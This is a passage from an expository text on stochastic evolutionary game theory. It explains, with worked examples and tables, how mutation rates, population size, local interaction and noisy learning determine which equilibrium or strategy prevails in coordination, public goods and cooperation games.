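- From the mixture, chance eliminates B about once every 2.6 billion steps. It almost never eliminates A.

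The population therefore spends more than 99.99% of its time in the mixture, and the three-state chain correctly predicts an abundance of about two-thirds for A. The same chain also works when mutation is extremely rare. When μ is well below 10⁻¹¹, the wait for a mutant is much longer than the mixture lasts, and the chain again predicts a population of A players.

With two strategies, the extended chain mainly helps explain the result, because the product formula already gives the exact distribution. The chain saves much more work when there are many strategies and only some of them coexist, because it needs one state for each strategy and one for each long-lived mixture, instead of one for every possible composition of the population. Adding more mixed states improves the approximation step by step but makes the chain larger.

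The transition probabilities are harder to obtain than in the original embedded chain. A mutant of a third type can invade a mixture of two others, and its fate depends on the numbers of all three, so the formula for a one-dimensional walk no longer applies. The modeller also has to know where the population spends long periods before choosing which states to add. The extended chain assigns no time to any mixture left out, which is the same error as in the original chain.

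## Does vanishing mutation select one equilibrium?

Economists use rare mutation to choose among equilibria. An *equilibrium* is a state in which nobody can earn more by switching strategy while everyone else stays put. A coordination game has several, such as everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right. Mutation gives the population a single stationary distribution whatever its starting state. If that distribution concentrates on one equilibrium as the mutation rate μ → 0, the model predicts that this equilibrium will prevail.

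Foster and Young introduced this idea in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (1990), which shares its title with Traulsen and Hauert's later review. A state is usually called *stochastically stable* if its share of time does not vanish as μ → 0. A different, older concept is the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which a few mutants cannot displace once everyone uses it. Both strategies in a coordination game meet this condition, so it does not single one out.

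*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) showed that stochastic stability can usually select one equilibrium. Individuals in these models respond to payoffs much more reliably than those in the copying models of the earlier sections, which changes what happens as mutation disappears.

### Counting simultaneous mutations

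In a simple version of the model, all N individuals update in every period. Each adopts the *best reply*, the strategy that would have earned the most against the previous period's population. With probability μ, an individual mutates and takes the other strategy.

Suppose a population of 10 plays a game in which two A players earn 2 each, two B players earn 1 each, and players who differ earn 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, individuals count themselves among their own opponents. When i individuals play A, A earns an average of 2i/10 and B earns (10 − i)/10, so the best reply is A if i is 4 or more and B if i is 3 or less.

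Suppose everyone plays B. If one, two or three individuals mutate, B is still the best reply, so in the next period everyone intends to play B again and the earlier mutations have no lasting effect. Only four or more mutations in the same period can move the population to A. To leave the state where everyone plays A, at least seven must mutate at once. For small μ, the probabilities per period are

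from all-B to A: about 210μ⁴

from all-A to B: about 120μ⁷

where 210 and 120 are the numbers of ways to choose four or seven individuals out of ten. At μ = 0.01, the probabilities are about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹².

In the long run, the population moves equally often in both directions, so the ratio of time spent with A as the best reply to time spent with B is the first probability divided by the second, or about 1.75/μ³.

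| Mutation rate | Mean wait to leave all-B | Mean wait to leave all-A | Time at A relative to time at B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| μ = 0.1 | 78 periods | 110,000 periods | 1,400 |
| μ = 0.01 | 500,000 periods | 860 billion periods | 1.7 million |
| μ = 0.001 | 4.8 billion periods | 8 × 10¹⁸ periods | 1.7 billion |

As μ falls, both waits grow, but the wait to leave all-A grows much faster. B's share of time tends to zero, so only all-A is stochastically stable. In *Learning*, Yildiz derives the same kind of ratio for a model in which a mutant picks either strategy with equal probability. This halves the rate of actual deviations but doesn't change the exponents, so the selected equilibrium is the same.

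Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that in large populations the process selects the risk-dominant strategy. That strategy is the best reply even when only half the population plays it, so more than half must mutate to make the other strategy the best reply.

In the example, A is also the better convention for everyone, but risk dominance can favour the worse one. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, use a game in which strategy 1 earns 8 against itself and 0 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 earns 4 against strategy 1 and 6 against itself. Strategy 2 is risk-dominant because it earns 5 against an even mixture, while strategy 1 earns 4. About 40% of the population must mutate to upset the better equilibrium, which pays 8, and about 60% to upset the worse one, so when mutation is rare the population spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium that pays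 6.

Young's model leads to the same conclusion for two-strategy coordination games through a different mechanism. In each period, one player from each role, such as a buyer and a seller, plays the game. Each sees an incomplete sample of recent plays and usually chooses the best reply to it. A switch between equilibria therefore requires mistakes to accumulate in the record of recent plays. *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence* (Sandholm and Pauzner, 1997) points out that population size does not matter in this model.

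### Why copying gives a different answer

In the copying models of the earlier sections, a single mutant can start a takeover. In the same game under pairwise comparison, with 10 individuals, average payoffs and β = 1, a lone A mutant takes over a population of B players with probability 4.4%, and a lone B mutant takes over a population of A players with probability 0.08%. In the rare-mutation limit, the population spends 98.2% of its time at A and 1.8% at B. At β = 0.1, it spends 60% at A and 40% at B.

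These shares stay positive because each move between A and B takes one mutation. If mutation becomes ten times rarer, both stays last about ten times as long, so their ratio does not change. Under best-reply updating, the same reduction makes the stay at B about 10,000 times as long and the stay at A about 10 million times as long.

Copying can also select one equilibrium, but only as the population grows. In *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations*, Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) let μ approach zero first and then N approach infinity. In the example with β = 0.1, A's share rises from 60% with 10 individuals to 99.3% with 100.

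The essential difference between the two kinds of model is whether individuals can move towards the less successful strategy without mutation. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, notes that individuals in the original model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob also in effect copy whichever strategy has earned more on average. But they move towards the less successful strategy only by mutation. Under pairwise comparison at finite β, a run of mistaken copying after one mutation can supply the second, third and fourth A player. As β approaches infinity, these mistakes disappear, and leaving an equilibrium again takes several mutations.

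### How long selection takes

A prediction about the long run is of little use if the population needs longer than anyone will wait. Under best-reply updating, the number of mutations needed to leave an equilibrium grows in proportion to N, so the wait grows exponentially. For the game with payoffs 2 and 1, starting with everyone playing B, at μ = 0.01:

| N | Simultaneous mutants needed | Mean wait |
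| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 500,000 periods |
| 20 | 7 | 1.4 billion periods |
| 40 | 14 | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ periods |
| 100 | 34 | 3 × 10⁴¹ periods |

Kandori, Mailath and Rob recognised the problem. According to Weidenholzer, they gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which so many people use that independent experiments by individuals are very unlikely to replace it in any reasonable time. They suggested that their model suits small populations best. Sandholm and Pauzner object that the model assumes individuals ignore their own influence on others, which they are most likely to do when the population is large.

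Sandholm and Pauzner also show that a growing population can stay permanently at the equilibrium it reached first. The probability that enough individuals mutate at once to cause a shift between equilibria falls exponentially with N. If N grows at least as fast as a large enough multiple of the logarithm of time, the probabilities of a shift in successive periods add up to a finite number. Only finitely many shifts then happen, and the population eventually settles at one equilibrium. As μ → 0, the probability that this is the equilibrium it reached first approaches one. Logarithmic growth is very slow, so a new technology with a growing number of users could easily meet the condition. With slower growth, the risk-dominant equilibrium still prevails.

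Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, argues that how quickly selection happens depends on who meets whom. History largely determines what a large population does when everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, but selection can be fast enough to affect its behaviour when people interact only with a few neighbours.

Suppose 100 individuals stand in a circle and play the same game only with their two neighbours. A player with one A neighbour and one B neighbour earns an average of 1 by playing A and ½ by playing B, so chooses A. Two adjacent A players therefore keep playing A, and the players on either side switch to it. At μ = 0.01, such a pair appears about once every 100 periods. Without further mutations, A then gains two players per period and fills the circle in another 49 periods. The well-mixed population of the same size would need 3 × 10⁴¹ periods.

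The reverse change is much harder. A small group of B players in a circle of A players shrinks from its edges, and B can take hold only if no two adjacent A players remain, which requires at least 50 mutants. More generally, if each individual has k neighbours on each side, k adjacent mutants can start the spread of a risk-dominant strategy. Weidenholzer gives an expected wait of order μ⁻ᵏ for small μ, whatever the population size.

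*Coordination and local interaction* (1998) reports an experiment with a three-player coordination game. Subjects in fixed groups quickly settled on the equilibrium with the highest payoff, while subjects who interacted with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. The result on the circle agrees with Ellison's prediction, but it does not show that rare mistakes were the cause. If the subjects started with a mixture of strategies, the risk-dominant one could have spread from existing clusters.

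Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability…*, shows that selection can also be faster when a population can make a large change in stages, resting at intermediate equilibria. A change that needs four simultaneous mutations takes on the order of μ⁻⁴ periods. If the population can rest after the first two, each stage takes on the order of μ⁻² periods. At μ = 0.01, ignoring constants, this reduces the wait from 100 million periods to about 20,000.

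This analysis also gives a test for games with many equilibria. The *radius* of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mutations that can take the population out of its *basin of attraction*, the states from which the process without mutation can lead to that equilibrium. The *coradius* is the number of mutations needed to reach the equilibrium from the state that requires the most. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one. In the ten-person example, all-A has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4.

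### When mutation rates depend on the state

These models usually leave the source of mutation unspecified. Blume observes in *How Noise Matters* that this approach can succeed only if the results do not depend too much on the kind of noise, but Bergin and Lipman show that the results can depend on it completely.

In their game with payoffs of 8 and 6, suppose mutations represent experiments. People who earn 8 have little reason to experiment, while people who earn 6 might try to reach the better equilibrium. Let the mutation rate be μ when strategy 2 is the best reply and μ^α when strategy 1 is. The probability of leaving the better equilibrium is then of order μ^(0.4αN), compared with μ^(0.6N) for the worse one. If α > 3/2, the better equilibrium is harder to leave in a large population, and the stationary distribution puts all its weight on it as μ → 0.

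Their general theorem covers any finite process and almost any way of adding mutation to it. For every stationary distribution of the process without mutation, suitable small mutation rates produce a long-run distribution arbitrarily close to it. Any mixture of absorbing states is stationary without mutation, so the modeller can obtain any such mixture by choosing how mutation rates vary between states.

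This theorem applies only if the mutation rates approach zero at different speeds. If one rate is a fixed multiple of the other, the multiple does not change which equilibrium is selected in the limit, because it does not affect the powers of μ. But under copying, a fixed multiple changes the limiting shares.

At any single value of μ, however, a lower mutation rate can be written as either a multiple or a power of μ. In the ten-person game, suppose individuals mutate at μ = 0.01 when A is the best reply and at 0.0001 when B is. The second rate is both μ/100 and μ². The probability of leaving all-B is now about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ per period, compared with 10⁻¹² for leaving all-A, and the population spends about 98% of its time at B. If the rates keep their hundredfold ratio as μ falls, A is 17 times as common as B by μ = 0.001. If the lower rate is always μ², B becomes increasingly dominant. A modeller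 who uses a single positive value of μ therefore cannot ignore a large difference in mutation rates between states on the grounds that it is only a constant factor.

One reply is to derive mutation rates from people's incentives. In *Evolution with Mutations Driven by Control Costs*, Weibull and van Damme let players reduce their probability of making a mistake, at a cost, and find that this supports selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium. Their related paper, *Evolution and Refinement with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities* (1999), confirms the result of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, but needs additional regularity conditions to confirm Young's.

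The payoffs suggest why the selection does not reverse when people take more care to avoid larger losses. In Bergin and Lipman's game, a mistake lowers a player's payoff by 8 − 4 = 4 when everyone else plays strategy 1, and by 6 − 0 = 6 when everyone else plays strategy 2. Such people therefore make fewer mistakes at the risk-dominant equilibrium, where everyone plays strategy 2. The same holds in every symmetric two-strategy coordination game, because A is risk-dominant exactly when the loss from a mistake is larger among A players (a − c) than among B players (d − b).

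In this game, strategy 1 can therefore prevail if people experiment because they are dissatisfied with earning 6, but strategy 2 keeps its advantage if they deviate by careless mistake. Choosing between these accounts requires evidence about why people deviate.

Weidenholzer attributes a second reply, based on local interaction, to Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi. On a circle, a fixed number of mutants can start the spread of the risk-dominant strategy, but the number needed to eliminate it grows with N. A given value of α can therefore reverse the selection in a small population but not in a sufficiently large one.

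Weidenholzer also describes an objection from Kim and Wong, who change which strategies mutants can adopt. Suppose A earns 3 against A and 2 against B, while B earns 0 against A and 4 against B, so A is risk-dominant. Now add a strategy C that always earns less than A or B, so players adopt it only by mutation. Against C, A earns −2W and B earns −W. If W is more than about three times the population size, one C mutant is enough to make B the best reply in a population of A players, and B becomes stochastically stable. On a circle, a C mutant affects only nearby players, and A is still stochastically stable if the population is large enough.

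### Noise in learning

In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) argue that models must include the noise in learning itself. If people sometimes fail to choose a best reply even without mutating, these errors become the main source of randomness as the mutation rate approaches zero.

In their model, an individual abandons its strategy if its payoff, including a random shock, falls below a target level. It then picks a random member of the population and usually copies that person's strategy. With probability μ, it instead adopts the strategy that person is not using, which may be the one it just abandoned. One mutation is enough to introduce a new strategy, and errors in learning can then spread it against selection.

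This makes the wait much shorter than when every step away from an equilibrium requires another mutation, though it can still be long in a large population.

Noisy learning can also change which equilibrium prevails. Let g(π) be the probability that an individual with average payoff π abandons its strategy when it reconsiders, and let x be the fraction playing A. For this model, the criterion of Fudenberg and Imhof says that, as μ → 0 and then N → ∞, A takes all the weight if

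∫₀¹ ln[g(π_B(x))/g(π_A(x))] dx > 0

and B does if the integral is negative. For two strategies, this agrees with Binmore and Samuelson's result.

For example, let A earn 8 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 4 against A and 5 against B. Everyone earns more when all use A than when all use B, but B is risk-dominant because it earns 4.5 against an even mixture, while A earns 4. Suppose the probability of abandoning a strategy falls linearly from 100% at a payoff of 0 to 1% at a payoff of 8. The integral is about 0.14, so A prevails.

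This happens because A players are very unlikely to abandon their strategy when A is common. A lone B player among A players is about 50 times as likely to abandon its strategy as they are, while a lone A player among B players is only about 2.6 times as likely to do so as they are. If the probability of abandonment instead falls exponentially with payoff, the logarithm reduces the integral to a comparison of average payoffs. The integral is then negative, and the risk-dominant strategy B prevails in the same game.

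## How do average frequencies depend on the mutation rate?

At any positive mutation rate, the population is mixed some of the time, and each strategy's abundance can differ from its value in the rare-mutation limit. The size of the difference depends on Nμ, the number of mutations per generation in the whole population, and not on μ alone. This is clearest without selection.

### Neutral strategies

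Take pairwise comparison at β = 0, in the version of Wu and colleagues where a mutant always switches to the other strategy. An individual copies its role model with probability one half, so

T⁺(i) = [(N − i)/N²] · [μN + (1 − μ)·i/2]

T⁻(i + 1) = [(i + 1)/N²] · [μN + (1 − μ)·(N − i − 1)/2]

By detailed balance, i and i + 1 users of A are equally likely if these two probabilities are equal. Their difference simplifies to

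T⁺(i) − T⁻(i + 1) = [(N − 2i − 1)/N²] · [μN − (1 − μ)/2]

The last bracket does not depend on i. It is zero when μ = 1/(2N + 1), which makes every state from 0 to N equally likely. At higher mutation rates the bracket is positive, and the distribution rises from both ends to a peak in the middle. At lower rates it is negative, and the distribution peaks at the two ends.

A single mutation rate can therefore produce any of the three shapes, depending on the size of the population. At μ = 0.001:

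| N | Nμ | Time with at least 90% playing the same strategy | Typical deviation from an even split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.05 | 82% | 46% of the population |
| 500 | 0.5 | 20% | 29% |
| 5,000 | 5 | less than 0.01% | 11% |

The abundance of each strategy is one half in all three rows, so the average alone does not show whether a population is usually almost uniform or usually mixed.

The exact turning point depends on the model. If a mutant picks either strategy at random, the flat distribution appears at μ = 1/(N + 1). For the neutral Moran process in which mutants always switch, Traulsen and colleagues found a critical rate of 1/(N + 2). This is about twice the rate for pairwise comparison, where neutral copying takes twice as long. Traulsen and colleagues derived their result from an approximation for large N. In simulations with 100 individuals they saw the distribution fall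 slightly towards the ends, and they concluded that it is exactly flat only as N goes to infinity. But the subtraction above, repeated for their process, gives a factor of (N + 2)μ − 1, so the distribution is exactly flat at every N. (Rounding the critical rate of 1/102 up to 0.01 would produce a slight fall of this kind.)

The distribution changes shape in the same way under selection. Traulsen and colleagues also simulated a prisoner's dilemma at one mutation rate and two population sizes. With 50 individuals, the distribution had its highest peak at universal defection and a smaller one at universal cooperation. With 10,000, it had a single peak at about 14% cooperators, the mixture at which selection and mutation balance in an infinite population.

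### Two strategies

With two strategies, mutation can change the size of the lead but usually not the leader. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved that A is more abundant than B exactly when

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2)

Neither μ nor β appears in this condition. It is the same condition that decides which strategy leads in the rare-mutation limit.

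The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose the two sides are equal. Then A's payoff advantage when A has i users equals B's advantage when B has i users. A is therefore as likely to gain a user in state i as B is in the mirror-image state N − i, so the stationary distribution is symmetric and each strategy has an abundance of one half. Raising a or b makes A more likely to gain users and less likely to lose them in every mixed state, which increases A's abundance. Raising c or d increases B's abundance in the same way.

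The argument needs four conditions:

- The number of A players changes by at most one per step.
- Mutation from A to B is as likely as mutation from B to A.
- Payoffs from different partners add up, so the payoff difference is a linear function of i.
- The strategies differ in the update rule only through that payoff difference.

Pairwise comparison and the Moran process with exponential fitness meet the last condition at any selection intensity, but the Moran process with linear fitness meets it only under weak selection.

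Population size can still change which strategy is more frequent on average. Suppose A earns 10 against A and 3 against B, while B earns 11 against A and 1 against B. Then A is more frequent when N > 18 and B when N < 18, whatever the mutation rate. If individuals also played against themselves, the condition for A to be more frequent would be a + b > c + d at every N.

Outside the class, the mutation rate can change which strategy is more common, even with only two strategies. For example, in a large population under the Moran process with fitness equal to payoff, suppose A earns 1 against A and 2 against B, while B earns 0.1 against A and 3 against B. When mutation is rare, the ratio of A's fixation probability to B's is the product of f_A/f_B over all mixtures. B's very low fitness among A players makes this product large, so the population spends nearly all its time playing A. When mutation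 is frequent enough to hold the population near an even split, only fitness near that split matters. B's fitness there is 1.55 and A's is 1.5, so B is more common.

### Switching between two mixtures

In a coordination game, an abundance can be an average over two very different situations. DeVille and Galiardi (2018) studied such games in *Finite-size effects and switching times for Moran dynamics with mutation*, using the Moran process with fitness equal to average payoff. In their model, an offspring has the opposite strategy to its parent with probability μ. One of their examples uses the stag hunt payoffs from earlier sections, which are 4 and 1 for cooperators and 3 and 2 for defectors.

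In an infinite population without mutation, universal defection and universal cooperation are both stable. With mutation, each becomes a mixture, and the two mixtures approach each other as μ rises. Their formula gives:

| μ | Cooperators in the lower mixture | Cooperators in the upper mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 2% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 13% | 77% |
| 0.08 | 29% | 55% |
| above 0.086 | 50% (a single mixture) | – |

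In a second example, where one strategy has a higher payoff against an even mixture, the less favoured of the two states disappears abruptly at a critical mutation rate.

An infinite population would stay forever near whichever mixture it reached first. A finite population eventually switches between them, so DeVille and Galiardi call the mixtures *metastable*. The mean time to leave the lower one is approximately

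C · exp(N·[ψ(x₀) − ψ(x₋)])

where x₋ is the fraction of cooperators in the lower mixture, x₀ the unstable point between the two, and C a factor that does not depend on N. The landscape ψ is defined as before, except that the transition probabilities now include mutation. A similar formula holds for the upper mixture.

With 1,000 individuals and μ = 0.05, the formulas predict that a population takes roughly 5 billion generations to leave the lower mixture and 15,000 to leave the upper one. The abundance of cooperation is therefore about 13%, although a simulation that started with cooperators could stay near 77% for thousands of generations. Doubling N would multiply the time to leave the lower mixture by about 80 million and the time to leave the upper one by about 190. Raising μ shortens both times because the mixtures move closer together and the barrier between them shrinks.

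DeVille and Galiardi checked their formula for leaving the lower mixture against 1,000 simulated runs with 1,000 individuals. They could test only mutation rates of 0.06 and above, because the switches took too long at lower rates. The formula agreed with the simulations until the mutation rate came close to the value at which the mixtures merge. The simpler diffusion approximation, which in principle gets the exponent wrong, gave indistinguishable results in this range.

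This example also lies outside the class covered by the two-strategy law. Individuals can play against themselves and a + b = c + d, so with exponential fitness the two strategies would be equally abundant at every mutation rate. With linear fitness, defectors have the advantage because they earn more from the other type than from their own. Even where an equal split is the only stable state, the average share of cooperators is below one half by an amount of order 1/N when μ < ½.

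### Three or more strategies

With more than two strategies, the ranking of strategies by average frequency can depend on the mutation rate in the standard models too. When mutation is rare, only contests between pairs of strategies matter. Frequent mutation keeps all the strategies present at once, and a strategy that does well in pairs may do badly in the full mixture.

*Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008) gives a criterion that covers both cases. It assumes a large population, weak selection (Nβ much less than 1) and a Moran process in which a mutant draws any of the K strategies with equal probability, including its parent's. Let a_ki be the payoff of strategy k against strategy i, and define

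L_k = (1/K) · Σᵢ (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii)

H_k = (1/K²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (a_ki − a_ij)

Each term of L_k compares strategies k and i against an even mixture of the two. H_k is the average payoff of k against an even mixture of all K strategies, minus the average payoff of all strategies against that mixture. Strategy k has an abundance above 1/K if

L_k + NμH_k > 0

and the strategy with the largest value of this sum is the most common. The abundance itself is approximately

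(1/K) · [1 + Nβ(1 − μ)·(L_k + NμH_k) / ((1 + Nμ)(2 + Nμ))]

For two strategies, H is always half of L, so the sum has the same sign at every mutation rate and the more common strategy stays the same. Its lead is proportional to (1 − μ)/(1 + Nμ), which falls as μ rises. In a large population, one mutation per generation halves the lead compared with when mutations are very rare.

Fudenberg and Imhof's three-strategy game, with payoff rows (1, 1, 2), (0.1, 2.5, 1) and (0.1, 1, 4), shows how the order can change. The definitions give L = (−0.567, −0.300, 0.867) and H = (−0.078, −0.211, 0.289). Strategy 3 leads at every mutation rate, but strategies 1 and 2 swap places where

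−0.567 − 0.078·Nμ = −0.300 − 0.211·Nμ

which happens at Nμ = 2. Strategy 2 does better than strategy 1 when the two compete alone, because it earns 2.5 against itself. In a mixture of all three, strategy 1 gains from earning 2 against strategy 3, where strategy 2 earns only 1.

With Nβ = 0.1, the abundances are:

| Nμ | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| close to 0 | 32.39% | 32.83% | 34.78% |
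| 2 | 33.13% | 33.13% | 33.73% |
| 10 | 33.30% | 33.27% | 33.43% |

The swap is real, but at Nμ = 10 the average frequencies of strategies 1 and 2 differ by only about 0.03 percentage points. Detecting this difference in a simulation would take an extremely long run.

The mutation rate can also change which strategy is most common. In one example from *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, cooperators earn 10 against each other and 1 against defectors, defectors earn 11 against cooperators and 2 against each other, and both players earn 0 in any encounter with a loner. Defectors therefore earn more than cooperators against every opponent except loners, against whom both earn nothing. Yet cooperators are the most common strategy when Nμ is below 2. When mutation is rare, the ranking depends on how well each strategy does in contests with the others, and cooperators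 have a much larger advantage over loners than defectors do. When Nμ is above 2, the ranking depends on average payoffs in the full mixture of strategies, and defectors are the most common.

A second example has the payoff rows (1, 0, 13), (0, 4.6, 8) and (0, 7, 9). Under the replicator equation, the only stable state is everyone playing strategy 1. By the criterion, strategy 3 nevertheless has the highest average frequency once Nμ exceeds 1.5. As Nμ rises, the ranking of the three average frequencies and the neutral value of one third takes six different forms. Simulations with only 30 individuals and Nβ = 0.09 agreed closely with the formula.

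The criterion also extends to some kinds of unequal mutation. If mutants adopt one strategy twice as often as each of the others, the modeller can list that strategy twice in the payoff matrix and treat all the listed strategies as equally likely.

The main restriction is weak selection. With 50 individuals and fitness equal to payoff, Fudenberg and Imhof's calculation for rare mutation gave strategy 1 a share of 8% and strategy 2 practically none, the reverse of their order under weak selection. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that when more than two players interact at a time, the order can change with selection intensity even for two strategies under rare mutation. The order can also depend on the imitation rule, and knowing it for both very weak and very strong selection is not enough to determine it for intermediate intensities.

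### Floors and the pull towards equality

Mutation sets a minimum average abundance for every strategy. In a Moran process, each newborn replaces a randomly chosen individual, so a strategy's long-run abundance equals its share of births. If the mutation rate is μ and a mutant's strategy is drawn uniformly from all K strategies, each strategy gets at least μ/K of births, however badly it does. The same minimum applies under pairwise comparison. With two strategies and μ = 0.1, each strategy's long-run abundance must be between 5% and 95%, so finding 5% cooperation is no evidence that selection supports cooperation.

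Strategies come close to the floor only under strong selection. In a very large population under pairwise comparison with β = 1, where A always earns 0.1 less than B and mutants draw from both strategies, A would disappear without mutation. At μ = 0.01 its frequency is about 9%, eighteen times the floor of 0.5%, and it rises to 30% at μ = 0.05 and 39% at μ = 0.1. Because the payoff difference is small, selection removes A so slowly that even modest mutation largely offsets it.

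As μ approaches 1, individuals pick strategies at random, and every abundance approaches 1/K at any selection intensity. Strategy k's small remaining deviation from 1/K has the same sign as H_k, because each strategy meets a nearly even mixture of all the others.

In additive games under introspection with unbiased mutation, the formula of Foster and colleagues implies that average cooperation moves linearly towards equality as μ increases, from its mutation-free level at μ = 0 to one half at μ = 1. In the earlier five-player public goods game with β = 5 and r = 3, cooperation rises from 12% without mutation to 31% at μ = 0.5. With r = 7, contributors get back more from their own contribution than they put in, so cooperation starts at 88% and falls to 69% over the same range.

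Biased mutation favors one strategy instead of moving average frequencies toward one half. A player who mutates to cooperation with probability 0.3 and to defection with probability 0.1 cooperates more than half the time even when defection has a slightly higher payoff, as long as β times the gain from defecting is below ln 2, or about 0.69. Under very strong selection for defection, the player's frequency of cooperation falls to 0.3, the probability of mutating to cooperation.

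### When cooperation first falls and then rises

In some populations, mutation also weakens the mechanism that supports cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks*, Chen, Chen and Fu (2026) modelled individuals with heritable traits, such as blood type or hair colour, who in the main analysis played only with others who shared a trait. A newborn inherits its parent's strategy and traits unless these mutate, so cooperators tend to share traits with other cooperators and benefit from each other's help.

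Strategy mutation breaks this link by introducing defectors among individuals who share a trait. For the donation game under weak selection, Chen and colleagues calculated the benefit-to-cost ratio above which cooperation has an abundance greater than one half. With an unlimited number of possible traits and three trait mutations per generation, their formula gives a threshold of 1.4 when strategy mutation is rare, 4.9 at Nμ = 10 and 35 at Nμ = 100.

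Strategy mutation also hinders cooperation in two related models. In *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026), the required ratio grows in proportion to the strategy mutation rate when that rate is high. *Phenotypic Assortment and the Evolution of Cooperation in Finite Periodic Phenotype Spaces* (2026) finds that more strategy mutation always makes the condition harder to meet. More trait mutation does not always do so, because with too little of it almost everyone has the same trait and cooperators cannot separate themselves from defectors.

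It might seem to follow that cooperation always declines as strategies mutate more often. But the required ratio determines only whether cooperation is above or below one half, while mutation also pulls the abundance towards one half from either side. In finite populations, Chen and colleagues found three patterns in the prisoner's dilemma:

- In a mild dilemma, cooperation starts above one half and declines steadily towards it.
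- In a dilemma of intermediate severity, cooperation follows a U shape. It first falls, as mutation breaks up the groups of cooperators, and ends up below one half. It then rises again as mutation overwhelms selection.
- In a harsh dilemma, cooperation is below one half even when mutation is rare, and it rises steadily towards one half as strategies become more random.

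## When does more mutation change which behaviour prevails?

Mutation pulls the average frequencies of strategies towards equality, but that alone cannot give a losing strategy more than an equal share. But mutants are also opponents, so if they arrive often enough to be present all the time, they change what every other strategy earns. A behaviour that disappears when mutation is rare can then become the most common one.

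### A steady supply of punishers

Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, simulated the public goods game in a population of N = 100, with groups of five, contributions of 1 and a multiplication factor of r = 3. *Punishers* contribute, and then each pays 0.3 per defector in the group to fine that defector 1. Selection is as strong as possible, so individuals always copy a role model who earns more, never copy one who earns less, and copy one who earns the same with probability 1/2. With probability μ, an individual instead takes a random strategy, which may be the one it already has.

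With only cooperators and defectors, defectors are more common at every mutation rate the simulations covered. Adding punishers doesn't change this when mutation is rare. A defector cannot invade a population of punishers, but a cooperator who doesn't punish can, because the two earn the same when there are no defectors. Cooperators eventually replace punishers by neutral drift, and the next defector then takes over. Neither a lone cooperator nor a lone punisher can displace defectors, so the population stays in that state.

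When mutation is frequent, punishers are always present, and defecting becomes expensive. A contributor gets back 3/5 of its own contribution, so contributing costs 0.4. A defector has four partners and pays 1 for each punisher among them. In a large population, cooperators therefore earn more than defectors if

4 × (fraction of punishers) > 0.4

so 10% punishers are enough. With three strategies, mutation alone keeps each one at a frequency of at least μ/3, which reaches 10% at μ = 0.3.

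Punishers make cooperation profitable but don't gain the most from it, because imposing fines lowers their own payoff. At high mutation rates, the simulated populations consisted mainly of cooperators. Traulsen and colleagues found two stable mixtures near μ = 0.2, one mostly cooperators and the other mostly defectors. Chance can move a finite population from one to the other. At μ = 0.5, only one stable mixture remains, and cooperators are the most common type in it.

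The composition at μ = 0.5 is easy to calculate for a large population. The strategy with the highest payoff gains from every comparison with another strategy and loses only through mutation, so its frequency x satisfies

(1 − μ)·x(1 − x) = μ(x − 1/3)

which gives x = √(1/3), or 58% cooperators. The same reasoning for the strategy with the lowest payoff gives 18% defectors, and the remaining 24% are punishers. In this mixture a cooperator earns about 0.56 more than a defector and 0.22 more than a punisher. Half of all updates are random here, and without selection each strategy would have a third of the population. Selection is therefore still doing a good deal of work, but it now favours cooperation.

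### When people can stay out

The second version of the game adds loners, who stay out for a fixed payoff of 1. The earlier cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners had long-run shares of 25%, 25% and 50% under rare mutation. With punishers in the game as well, the embedded chain has four states. If each mutant adopts one of the three absent strategies with equal probability, the chances that a mutant changes the state are:

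| From | to cooperators | to defectors | to loners | to punishers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators | – | 1/3 | 0 | 1/(3N) |
| Defectors | 0 | – | 1/3 | 0 |
| Loners | 1/6 | 0 | – | 1/6 |
| Punishers | 1/(3N) | 0 | 0 | – |

In a population of 100, it takes an average of 300 mutants to end a period of punishment and about three to end any other period. Solving the chain gives cooperators, defectors and loners a share of 2/(8 + N) each, and punishers a share of

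(2 + N)/(8 + N)

For N = 100, the shares are 1.9% each and 94%. The result depends on loners, even though they are rare, because they provide the only way out of a population of defectors.

With selection this strong and mutation this rare, these shares depend only on N and the ranking of payoffs, so changing the fine or the multiplication factor has no effect unless it changes the ranking. The sizes of the payoffs start to matter when μ rises. At high mutation rates cooperators prevail with or without loners, because other strategies no longer have to displace a uniform population of defectors. With all four strategies available, punishers therefore prevail when mutation is rare, and cooperators who leave the punishing to others prevail when it is frequent.

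### Repeated games

*Direct reciprocity* is cooperation in repeated games where players respond to their partner's earlier moves. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, studied the indefinitely repeated donation game. In their main model, a strategy consists of the probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability q of cooperating after the partner defected. All players update at the same time by pairwise comparison with β = 10, and a mutant draws p and q at random.

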